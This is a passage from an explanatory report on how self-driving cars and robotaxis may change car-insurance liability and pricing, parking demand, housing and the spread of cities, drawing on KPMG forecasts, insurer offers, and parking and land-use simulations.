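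German law reaches a similar result through an older rule. A vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for harm the vehicle causes even if the keeper was not careless, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays. For self-driving cars, the law doubles the usual limit on liability for injuries to €10 million per accident. But this insurance covers only the keeper's liability to other people, so an injured keeper would normally have to claim against the maker. An EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 makes such claims easier, partly by treating software as a product.

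In the United States each state has its own rules.

| | Who pays the victim first | What the victim has to show | How the maker comes to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The car's insurer | The car caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer recovers the money |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | The vehicle's operation caused the harm | The insurer recovers the money, or the keeper claims for their own injuries |
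| Most US states | Whoever was at fault, or that person's insurer | Someone was careless, or the product was defective | The victim sues, or an insurer that has paid recovers the money |

In about a dozen states, injury claims differ from the last row because people claim on their own insurance first. States have also begun to decide who counts as the driver, without necessarily deciding who pays. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, but only for traffic offences. It isn't obvious who that owner would be for a Cybercab, because the buyer owns the car but subscribes to the system. Florida courts can hold car owners liable when someone they let drive is careless, but it is unclear whether this applies when software is driving.

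#### The Cybercab as the hard case

Tesla requires Cybercab owners to buy their own insurance, even though its software does all the driving, as Muller reports.

If a Cybercab in Austin drove through a red light and caused a cyclist $200,000 of harm, the cyclist could claim on the owner's policy. The insurer might refuse to pay because the owner was only a passenger and did nothing careless. Even if the insurer paid, the policy might cover only $30,000, the minimum Texas requires per injured person. To recover the rest, the cyclist would have to sue Tesla and prove a defect. If the same car were approved for use in London, the insurer would pay the cyclist in full and then decide whether to try to recover the money from Tesla.

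American insurers will probably pay many small claims on these policies anyway, because arguing over them costs too much. Lawsuits over serious injuries would then determine how much of the total Tesla pays.

How claims costs are split between insurers and manufacturers affects the price of cover. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $500 a year in claims for each Cybercab. If it can recover 60% of that from Tesla, at a legal cost of $50, its net cost is $250. Tesla's cost rises by $300, which it could pass on by adding $25 a month to the subscription. Owners' insurance bills would fall, and insurers would collect less in premiums, but owners as a group would save nothing because their subscriptions would cost more.

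### Discounts for self-driven miles

Some insurers already charge less for automated miles, but so far mostly for miles a person supervises. Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reports that Lemonade cuts its per-mile rate by about 50% while Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on. Lemonade introduced the offer in Arizona in January and then in Oregon. In October it extended the offer to Teslas with older computers, in states including Arizona and Colorado.

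The policy depends on data from the car to distinguish automated driving from human driving, and Lemonade expects to lower rates further as Tesla updates the software, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla’s Data* (2026). If all of a $2,098 premium depended on mileage, someone who used the system for half of their driving would save about $525 a year.

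A 50% discount reflects one insurer's expectations about claims, and it may partly be a way to win customers. It is much larger than the measured effect of simpler technology. KPMG quotes an IIHS researcher who found that cars with front crash prevention had 7% to 15% fewer property damage liability claims than similar cars without it.

The insurer Roamly announced a dedicated policy for the Cybercab in November, five days after Tesla opened orders. Scott reports that it will be available wherever Tesla sells the car and will also use data straight from the vehicle. The announcement does not include a price. If Roamly and its competitors charged 70% less than AAA's average, in line with 80% fewer claims that each cost 50% more, the earlier estimate for a mile in a Cybercab would fall by nearly 10 cents.

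Insurers will probably need more data before they offer larger discounts. NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, argues that insurers need credible figures on the frequency, severity and causes of automated cars' losses, and on repair costs, before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026)).

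Actuaries have a formula for deciding how far to trust a short record. They combine a city's own claims rate with the average for all cities, and the weight on the city's own rate is roughly

weight = claims ÷ (claims + *k*)

where *k* is smaller when cities differ more from one another. With *k* at 100, a city with 50 claims gets a weight of one third, and one with 300 claims gets three quarters. A safer car earns its discount more slowly, because it produces fewer claims to learn from. With 80% fewer claims, it takes five times as many miles to reach the same weight.

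Jang applied a version of this to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The cities' own records got weights of only 0.12 to 0.46, so even where Waymo has driven a lot, more than half of each city's estimate came from the average. For a new city, which has no record, Jang suggests relying most on data from cities with similar streets and traffic, but calculates that it would take about 12 cities to show whether this works better than simpler methods. Waymo already serves 15, though it has driven much less in the newer ones.

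Software updates make old claims less useful for predicting future ones, because a new release can change how a whole fleet drives overnight, whereas human drivers as a group change slowly. If an insurer waits for several years of claims, its data will come from software that is no longer in use.

### Fleets, makers and shared software

Every household that gives up a car also cancels the insurance on it. The miles it then travels by robotaxi are covered by the fleet's insurance, which insurers may price differently. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that insurers are starting to write such policies because standard ones did not account for crashes by self-driving cars. Charging by the mile suits a vehicle that drives 60,000 miles a year and whose service area may double in a month.

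A large fleet may not need much insurance. At the claims rate in the Swiss Re study, 20,000 robotaxis driving 60,000 miles a year each would face about 520 liability claims a year. If crashes were unrelated, the total would stay within about 9% of that in most years. A company that can predict its claims this well can pay them itself, which is called self-insurance, and buy cover only for very large losses. Total premiums would then fall by more than the cost of crashes does.

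But crashes are related when every car runs the same software. Suppose an insurer covers 50,000 Cybercabs, each driven 15,000 miles a year, with one $21,000 claim for every 1.4 million miles. In a normal year it would pay about 540 claims, or $11 million. If a faulty update made crashes ten times as common for three months, the insurer would pay an extra $25 million.

If such a fault has a 5% chance of happening each year, it adds only about 11% to the average cost of claims, but the insurer still needs enough reserves to pay more than three times the usual amount in a single year. It can spread this risk by covering cars from several makers or buying reinsurance, but not by adding more Cybercabs, since they would all have the same fault.

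Tesla sells car insurance itself in some states. A maker that insures its own cars already has the driving data and avoids lawsuits between insurer and maker over defects. But it also concentrates its risk, because one bad update would hurt its car sales and insurance business and raise its product liability costs at the same time. Regulators may object for other reasons. Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026) reports that New York rejected the company's application because it wanted to cover only Teslas.

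### Prices for people who still drive

Insurers already charge risky drivers more, so a human driver's premium need not rise just because other people have stopped driving. In the example where self-driving cars cover half of all miles, claims for human drivers still cost 5 cents a mile.

Fixed expenses could raise premiums for people who still drive themselves. If half of the industry's $50 billion in expenses stayed the same however many people it insured, and human drivers ended up paying all of that half, their break-even premium would rise from 6.7 to 7.5 cents a mile, or 12.5%. In KPMG's example of the effect on insurers, a 50% fall in premiums raises claims and expenses from 102.9% of premiums to 116.9%, because some costs hardly shrink. Insurers would have to cut costs, raise prices or merge.

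The mix of drivers would change too. If teenagers, heavy drinkers and people with failing eyesight were the first to stop driving, the remaining drivers would be safer on average and cheaper to insure. But early robotaxi riders are mostly aged 25 to 44, so this may not happen. Self-driving cars also cost more to repair, which could make human drivers' liability claims more expensive, though human drivers may hit these cars less often, as they do with Waymo's. None of this seems likely to make human driving unaffordable while most cars still have drivers.

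### KPMG's forecast and the premiums that followed

KPMG forecast in 2015 that losses from American car accidents would fall by about 40% by 2040, and that the personal insurance sector would shrink by 60%. The claims cost per mile below is calculated from KPMG's other figures.

| | 2013 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per accident | 280,000 | 1.6 million |
| Cost per accident | $14,000 | $35,000 |
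| Claims cost per mile | 5.0¢ | 2.2¢ |
| Total losses | $145 billion | $85 billion |
| Personal car insurance | 87% | 58% |
| Commercial car insurance | 13% | 28% |
| Product liability | 0% | 14% |

The forecast implies that vehicle miles grow by about a third, which offsets part of the fall in accidents. Insurance Journal notes that the dollar figures are nominal, so part of the increase in cost per accident is inflation. With inflation of 2.5% a year, $35,000 in 2040 would be worth about $18,000 in 2013 money, and total losses would fall by 70% in real terms.

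About a third of the expected fall in personal insurance comes from fleets and manufacturers taking over losses, rather than from safer cars. If personal policies kept their 87% share of losses, they would cover $74 billion in 2040, but KPMG expected them to cover less than $50 billion. The 60% fall in personal insurance therefore overstates how much total crash losses would fall.

KPMG made its forecast more extreme in 2017. It predicted that the car insurance industry would shrink by 71%, or $137 billion a year, by 2050, according to Automotive Fleet's *Auto Insurance Industry Could Shrink 70% by 2050* (2017). Those figures imply a starting point of about $193 billion a year. By 2050, product liability would account for 57% of losses and personal policies for 22%, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2017). KPMG also expected most travel in cities and suburbs to be on demand, instead of in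 personal vehicles, by 2024.

That date has passed and most Americans still drive their own cars. KPMG's first forecast, that fully self-driving cars would be widely available in 2025, was also wrong. Personal car insurance premiums rose to more than $300 billion in 2023, over 50% above KPMG's implied starting point. AAA's average premium for a new car rose 24% between 2025 and 2026, though a change in its mix of vehicles may account for some of the increase.

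The increase doesn't disprove the mechanism KPMG proposed, since robotaxis drive only about one in every 13,000 miles, but it shows how much ordinary changes in repair bills, medical costs and lawsuits can matter. KPMG's 2040 figure could still turn out right if self-driving cars spread quickly in the 2030s, although the path it predicted to that figure was wrong from the start.

Goldman Sachs's 2026 forecast implies a much smaller change by 2035. It gives no figure for total premiums, but it forecasts 3 million self-driving vehicles in the United States, which allows a rough estimate if they have 80% fewer claims and each claim costs 50% more. If all were private cars driven 10,000 miles a year, they would cut the national cost of claims by about 0.7%. If all were robotaxis driven 60,000 miles a year, a fifth of those miles without passengers, the cut would be about 3%. Spread over nine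 years, even the larger cut would be too small to notice beside the change in a single year like 2026.

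## Estimating the effects on parking, housing and the spread of cities

Land use will probably respond to self-driving cars more slowly than insurance does, because insurers reprice policies every year and buildings last for decades. If fewer parked cars take up space in dense areas, that land can be used for homes and offices, and more people can live and work near the centre. But cities could also spread out if easier travel makes people willing to take longer trips and live farther out, where land is cheaper.

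Robotaxis mainly strengthen the first force, because each one can replace several parked cars and fares discourage long commutes. Private self-driving cars mainly strengthen the second, because they make long commutes easier and still need parking.

### How much land parking takes

Chester, Fraser and colleagues estimated in *Parking Infrastructure* (2015) that parking took up 14% of the land inside the cities of Los Angeles County in 2010. They based the estimate on the growth of buildings and roads since 1900. Streetsblog LA's *18.6 Million Spaces and Still Rising* (2015) reports from the same study that the county had 15 million spaces off the street and 3.6 million on it. That is about three for every car, according to Georgia Tech's *How much parking LA* (2015). Roughly one is at home, and the other two are at places the car might visit.

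A household that gives up a car no longer needs any parking spaces for it, while one with a private self-driving car may stop using the space at work but still needs the one at home.

In the invented region used earlier, households gave up 6.5% of their cars, but robotaxis replaced some of them, so the total number of vehicles fell by 5.5%. If that total fell by the same share in Los Angeles County and parking shrank in proportion, about a million parking spaces, covering 0.8% of the land in its cities, would become unnecessary.

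Much larger figures come from simulations in which everyone switches. Kondor, Santi and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale estimation of parking requirements for autonomous mobility on demand systems*, found that fleets could serve all private-car trips with over 85% fewer vehicles and parking spaces, or up to 92% fewer with shared rides. Another simulation, *Exploring the Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Parking Demand*, estimated that parking demand could fall by up to 90%, but only among people who use the fleet. Later writers sometimes omit that condition, as when *Less workplace parking with fully autonomous vehicles* describes the result as a 90% reduction in urban parking demand.

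*Parking Spaces in the Age of Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang and Guhathakurta, 2017) gives a more useful figure for the early years. It simulated a fleet on Atlanta's real road network and found that the fleet would cut parking land by 4.5% if it won 5% of the market. That is consistent with a 90% cut for the people who switch and none for everyone else. When the fleet had to pay for parking, its demand for spaces moved from downtown to adjacent low-income neighbourhoods, so downtown gained land while those neighbourhoods got the parked robotaxis.

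Private self-driving cars could save some space too, because they can park closer together when nobody has to open a door in the garage. SSTI's *Studies suggest autonomous vehicles will have reduced parking requirements* (2018) reports that 40% to 50% more of them would fit in the same area, so the same number of cars would need about 30% less land. Garages that also serve ordinary cars would save less.

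### Where private self-driving cars would wait

A private self-driving car can drop its owner at the office and then park somewhere cheaper. Corey Harper and Constantine Samaras modelled this for Seattle. Their maps in *American Scientist* show cars leaving downtown garages for cheaper lots nearby, with the downtown lots empty once every car drives itself. Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, reports that Harper and colleagues used a Seattle model to estimate a saving of about $18 a day for each user and a 2.5% increase in vehicle travel.

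Millard-Ball argues that many self-driving cars would drive around instead of parking. An hour of driving costs $1.98 at 14 km/h, the average speed on downtown San Francisco's main streets in the afternoon peak, but only 48 cents at 2 km/h. The cheapest place for a car to wait is therefore a traffic jam, which it makes worse. In his simulation, each circling car turned into the slowest street at every junction. Fewer than 4,000 of them, under 15% of the number parked downtown at the busiest time, slowed those streets to below 2 km/h.

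He then worked out the cheapest option for each of 86,453 daily car trips to downtown San Francisco, assuming electric cars.

| Cheapest option | Share of trips | Cost per trip | Extra driving per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 39.9% | $0.64 | 1.7 miles |
| Keep an existing free space | 39.4% | $0 | None |
| Drive to free street parking | 12.7% | $1.34 | 6.4 miles |
| Go home | 7.9% | $0.65 | 3.1 miles |

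The average cost of parking fell from $4.66 a trip to 48 cents. Studies of parking prices suggest that trips rise by about 3% when the price falls by 10%. Millard-Ball applied that relationship to a 90% cut and estimated 98% more trips. The detours and circling added another 8%, for a total of 106%. Other assumptions gave results from 62% to 152%.

The increase in trips is the weakest part of this estimate, because it extrapolates a relationship between prices and trips to a very large price cut. Millard-Ball cites evidence of a smaller effect. In central Portland, a $6 daily fee reduces the share of people who drive alone from 62% to 46%, so removing the whole fee would raise solo driving by about 35%, not 98%. Garages could also cut their prices instead of standing empty, which would reduce circling but still make driving to the centre cheaper. San Francisco's streets also could not easily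 carry twice the traffic. Millard-Ball calls the result an illustration, and the more reliable conclusion is that parking charges would no longer do much to limit traffic.

Robotaxis would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Their riders wouldn't pay for parking either, but they would pay a fare. A company would have the same reason as a private owner to let its idle vehicles circle at midday.

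### When a parking space becomes a home

Developers need whole sites, but people who give up their cars free parking spaces one at a time. A lot with 100 spaces covers about three quarters of an acre. If a tenth of its users give up their cars, the owner has ten empty spaces but no site to build on. Across ten such lots, the remaining cars would fit in nine, but each lot may have a different owner. Private self-driving cars could free some sites faster than a partial switch to robotaxis would, because their owners would stop using the most expensive lots first and might empty them completely.

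Street parking spaces, about a fifth of all parking spaces in Los Angeles County, belong to the public and cannot be used for housing. *Making the Most of Curb Spaces*, a study of Austin, suggests giving them to pedestrians or using them to add road capacity.

Zoning can also keep parking in place, because many cities require a minimum number of spaces with each new building, whether or not residents want them. Millard-Ball notes that Chandler, Arizona, now lets passenger loading zones replace up to 40% of the required parking. But LA County Planning's *Parking recommendations* (2023) found that ending the minimum typically does not reduce the parking built with new housing, because most developers think apartments need spaces to sell or rent. Developers would build fewer spaces only once enough tenants had stopped asking for them.

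Even where the rules allow housing, developers will build it only if it is profitable. Suppose an apartment costs $400,000 to build, not counting land. If it sells for $480,000, a developer can offer up to $80,000 for its share of the site. If it sells for $390,000, the site stays a car park, even if the car park is half empty. Downtown Buffalo has used half its land for parking, and land in such places may be available because few people want to build there. Multi-storey garages are harder to reuse than open lots, although some new ones in Cincinnati and Denver are designed so that they can be converted to homes or shops.

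### Why rents fall with distance

People pay more for a home near their work because it saves them travel. Economists expect rents to adjust until moving one mile farther out saves as much in rent as it adds in travel costs:

fall in rent per square foot, per mile = yearly cost of travelling one more mile ÷ size of the home in square feet

For a commuter who drives at 30 mph, values time at $20 an hour and pays 24 cents a mile to run the car, each mile costs 91 cents, including 67 cents for time. With 460 one-way trips a year, living a mile closer to work is worth about $35 a month.

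If a self-driving car makes travel time 35% less burdensome, the time cost falls to 43 cents a mile and the total to 67 cents, so living a mile closer is worth only $26 a month. The $9.07 that used to cover a 10-mile commute now covers 13.5 miles, about 35% farther, though the match with the first 35% is a coincidence. With AAA's 2026 running cost of 29 cents a mile, the commuter could live 32% farther out.

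The effects depend mainly on how the cost of the vehicle changes, as the next table shows. The table leaves out parking charges and the fixed costs of owning a car, which don't change with distance.

| How the person commutes | Time, per mile | Vehicle, per mile | Distance for $9.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 67¢ | 24¢ | 10.0 miles |
| Private self-driving car, parked near work | 43¢ | 24¢ | 13.5 miles |
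| Private self-driving car, sent home after each trip | 43¢ | 48¢ | 9.9 miles |
| Robotaxi at $1.00 a mile | 43¢ | $1.00 | 6.3 miles |
| Robotaxi at 36 cents a mile | 43¢ | 36¢ | 11.4 miles |

Sending the car home doubles its mileage and cancels the gain. Robotaxi riders would have a reason to live closer to work than they do now, unless fares fell below about 47 cents a mile. None of the bank or consultancy fare forecasts for 2035 discussed earlier is close to that.

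### Why some model cities spread and others become denser

*Self-driving cars will change cities* (Zakharenko, 2016) models a typical American city with one centre and 1.92 million workers, where all commuters travel by private car. In the model, self-driving cars halve the cost of time on the road and end up costing no more to own than ordinary cars. Almost all of them park during the day in a belt just outside the business district, and firms take over the parking space this frees inside it. Rents rise by 34% at the centre but fall by 42% where the commuters' homes used to begin. The city covers 7.1% more land, and the average commute is 13.9% longer.

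Private self-driving cars move parking out of the centre. The total land used for parking also grows, by 7.4%, because more people commute by car.

*Self-Driving Cars and the City* (Larson and Zhao, 2017), a draft of a later article, found much larger changes. It models a city of 450,000 households, based on Charlotte, Indianapolis, Kansas City and San Antonio. In the model, the cost of an hour's commuting falls from 50% of the hourly wage to 20%.

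| Where cars wait during the day | Change in the city's land area |
|---|---|
| Downtown, as now | +33% |
| At home, with homes or offices on the old downtown parking land | Smaller city |
| At home, with offices on that land and all cars electric | +12% |
| In use as shared electric robotaxis, or in a lot at the city's edge | +45% |

In the first case, land prices next to the business district fall by 44%. In the second, the return trips make living far away expensive again, as in the commuter example, so people want to live closer in. Offices are a better use of the old parking land than homes, because the extra space raises wages by 4%. A forecast that assumes all the freed downtown land becomes housing could therefore be wrong even if developers build on all of it.

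The 12% increase with electric cars is little evidence of what self-driving would do, since ordinary electric cars alone enlarge the model city by 12.6%. The 45% increase depends on very cheap rides. Larson and Zhao assume 30.1 cents a mile plus 3.1 cents a minute, which is about 36 cents a mile at 30 mph and less than a twelfth of Waymo's current price. At $1 a mile, robotaxis would be much more likely to lead people to live closer to the city center.

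The two models' results differ partly because they make different assumptions about housing. Zakharenko ties the size of each lot to what its household spends on everything else, so people do not buy bigger lots just because land is cheap. Larson and Zhao let households choose more space when it gets cheaper, which is the main way a city with a fixed population spreads. The published version of their paper, Zhao and Larson's *Self-driving cars and the city* (2020), still finds sprawl in some cases and greater density in others.

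#### Cities with good public transport

Automated public transport can draw people into cities. *Spatial effects of automated driving* (Gelauff, Ossokina and Teulings, 2017) models the Netherlands with about 3,000 districts, based on where 60,000 employees live and work and how they commute. In its full-automation scenario, time in a car feels 20% less burdensome. Shared vehicles also replace buses, trams and some metro lines, carry passengers door to door, and take only 20% longer than a direct car trip.

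| Change | Where people move | Distance between home and work |
|---|---|---|
| Easier car travel only | From cities to suburbs and the countryside | +15.9% |
| Better public transport only | Into cities | +15.1% |
| Both | Into the biggest cities and their suburbs | +26.3% |

If both car travel and public transport improve, smaller, isolated cities and rural areas lose residents. These shifts are modest, at most 3% of a region's population, but they still affect land prices. Prices fall in cities and rise elsewhere if only car travel improves, and the reverse happens if only public transport improves.

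The published article, *Spatial and welfare effects of automated driving* (2019), reaches the same conclusions and attributes up to 10% of the total benefit to people moving and land changing use. Its model does not allow parking land to be converted to other uses, so it may understate how strongly cities would attract people. It also assumes that cities replace lost parking fees with other charges on traffic. A Dutch summary, *Zelfrijdend vervoer leidt tot trek naar de Randstad en meer welvaart* (Gelauff, Ossokina and Teulings, 2018), cites an expectation that cities will not have fully self-driving transport until around 2070.

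American cities have fewer public transport riders to benefit. *Anticipating land-use impacts of self-driving vehicles in the Austin, Texas, region* estimates that the city of Austin would have 5.3% fewer households if all cars drove themselves, and 5.6% fewer if people mostly shared robotaxi rides. Areas outside the city would gain households in both cases. In the second case, households would move out even though the city would have 62.9% more land available for development.

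Most of these models also assume that a city has one centre or that its biggest centre dominates. Bertaud, in *Self-driving cars in the Evolving Urban Landscape*, points out that most American commutes run from suburb to suburb. Those commuters usually park free, so they would benefit little from empty downtown garages, but easier driving could still lead them to move farther out.

*Autonomous vehicles, urban deployment, and welfare effects* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the most recent model, which covers both private and shared self-driving cars. In this model, private cars need a parking space at home and another at work, while shared cars park outside the city at night and free land inside it. The city can grow or shrink, depending on how cheap travel becomes and what proportion of the cars are shared. A forecast of sprawl therefore needs to include the ownership mix as well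 as the number of self-driving cars.

### Where people say they would live

Models predict sprawl because researchers assume that people will mind travel time less in a self-driving car, but the survey evidence for this is weak. In *Autonomous Driving and Residential Location Preferences*, Krueger, Rashidi and Dixit (2019) asked 512 Sydney commuters to choose a combination of home and way of getting to work. Each person made eight choices, with varying rents, house sizes, neighbourhoods, travel times and travel costs.

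On average, people would pay A$25.30 to save an hour of commuting in an ordinary car and A$24.00 in a self-driving one. The 5% difference is not statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about A$15 to A$36 for the self-driving car. The survey therefore provides little support for the 20% to 60% reductions in the models above, though it doesn't clearly rule out the smaller ones. Respondents also had to imagine the self-driving car, and people who had often slept in one on their commute might answer differently.

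In a Texas survey of 1,088 people, cited by Krueger and colleagues, 81.5% said they would not consider moving once self-driving cars were available. Some of the remaining 18.5% may want to live closer to the city center rather than farther out. People also move for schools, family and jobs, so it would take many years for them to relocate even if their preferences changed quickly.

Planetizen's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Probably Won't Induce Sprawl* adds that growth plans and limits on infrastructure already restrict building at the edge of many cities. That is a good reason to expect less sprawl where controls are strict. Elsewhere, developers who see demand for distant homes may be able to get the rules changed.

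As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured an effect of robotaxis on rents or house prices, and there are still too few robotaxis for an effect to be visible.

### Congestion as a brake

If many people move farther out, they add traffic and slow one another's commutes. In the commuting example, a private self-driving car allows a 13.5-mile trip at 30 mph for the same cost as before. If traffic slows to 25 mph, the distance falls to 11.9 miles, and at 19.5 mph the advantage is gone.

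Li and colleagues find that models without congestion overestimate how far a city will spread and how much its residents will gain. Zakharenko's main results have this problem, because commuter traffic at the busiest point rises by 28% in his model without slowing down. He suggests that automated cars could use road space well enough to offset the extra traffic, and cites estimates that they raise road capacity by 7% to 200%. That range is too wide to be much help in forecasting, and large gains may require cars that communicate with one another.

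### Lost revenue, and charges that could replace it

In Millard-Ball's example, every driver who now pays to park downtown finds a cheaper alternative. Those drivers pay about $400,000 each weekday, or $100 million a year. If all of that money went to garages and included San Francisco's 25% parking tax, the city would lose about $20 million a year and the garages $80 million. RAND's *Bargain-Hunting Robocars Could Spell the End for Downtown Parking* (2019) warns that owning a downtown garage might no longer be viable, and suggests that cities charge vehicles to enter the centre.

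Fuel-tax revenue would fall mainly because the cars are electric. Suppose fuel taxes are 50 cents a gallon and petrol cars average 25 miles a gallon, so drivers pay 2 cents a mile. The 30 million cars given up in the earlier example would have brought in $6 billion a year. That revenue would be lost if electric robotaxis replaced those cars, but it would also be lost if people switched to driving electric cars. A charge of 1.6 cents a mile on the robotaxis' 375 billion vehicle miles would replace it.

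A charge per mile would not stop cars from circling. At 2 km/h, a car covers about 1.2 miles in an hour, so a charge of 10 cents a mile would add only 12 cents an hour. Millard-Ball therefore proposes a second charge for time spent on the street, whether the car is moving or parked. If a garage costs $4.00 an hour and circling costs 48 cents, a charge of $3.52 an hour would remove the incentive to circle. Cheap public parking at the edge of the centre would also get cars off the street, but it would make driving into town cheaper and attract more trips.

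Zakharenko, by contrast, argues that empty cars leaving the centre in the morning should travel free, because they use the emptier side of the road and a charge would push them to park on valuable land downtown. But the cars in his model drive straight to a parking belt, while those in Millard-Ball's stay in the centre and congest it. A charge that varies by street and time could address both concerns if it were high for cars lingering downtown and low or zero for those driving out against rush-hour traffic.

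A kerb fee of $1 for each pickup adds 24% to the price of a 4.25-mile ride at $1 a mile, but only 5% to a 20-mile ride. It would discourage short robotaxi trips in crowded streets but do almost nothing to stop people from living far away. A mileage charge would do more to discourage long commutes. In the commuting example, about 23 cents a mile would cancel the whole advantage of the private self-driving car.

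Parking rules can limit the number of cars that park for free on residential streets, including the low-income streets identified in the Atlanta simulation. Many American cities let visitors park on residential streets for two hours, but a self-driving car could move every two hours. Ending the two-hour exemption would help residents, but unless the city also charged for road use, some of the cars would circle or drive home instead.

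Such charges are usually unpopular, and few cities have them. Almost nobody owned a self-driving car in early December 2026, and Millard-Ball argues that a charge on them would be easiest to introduce before many people do.
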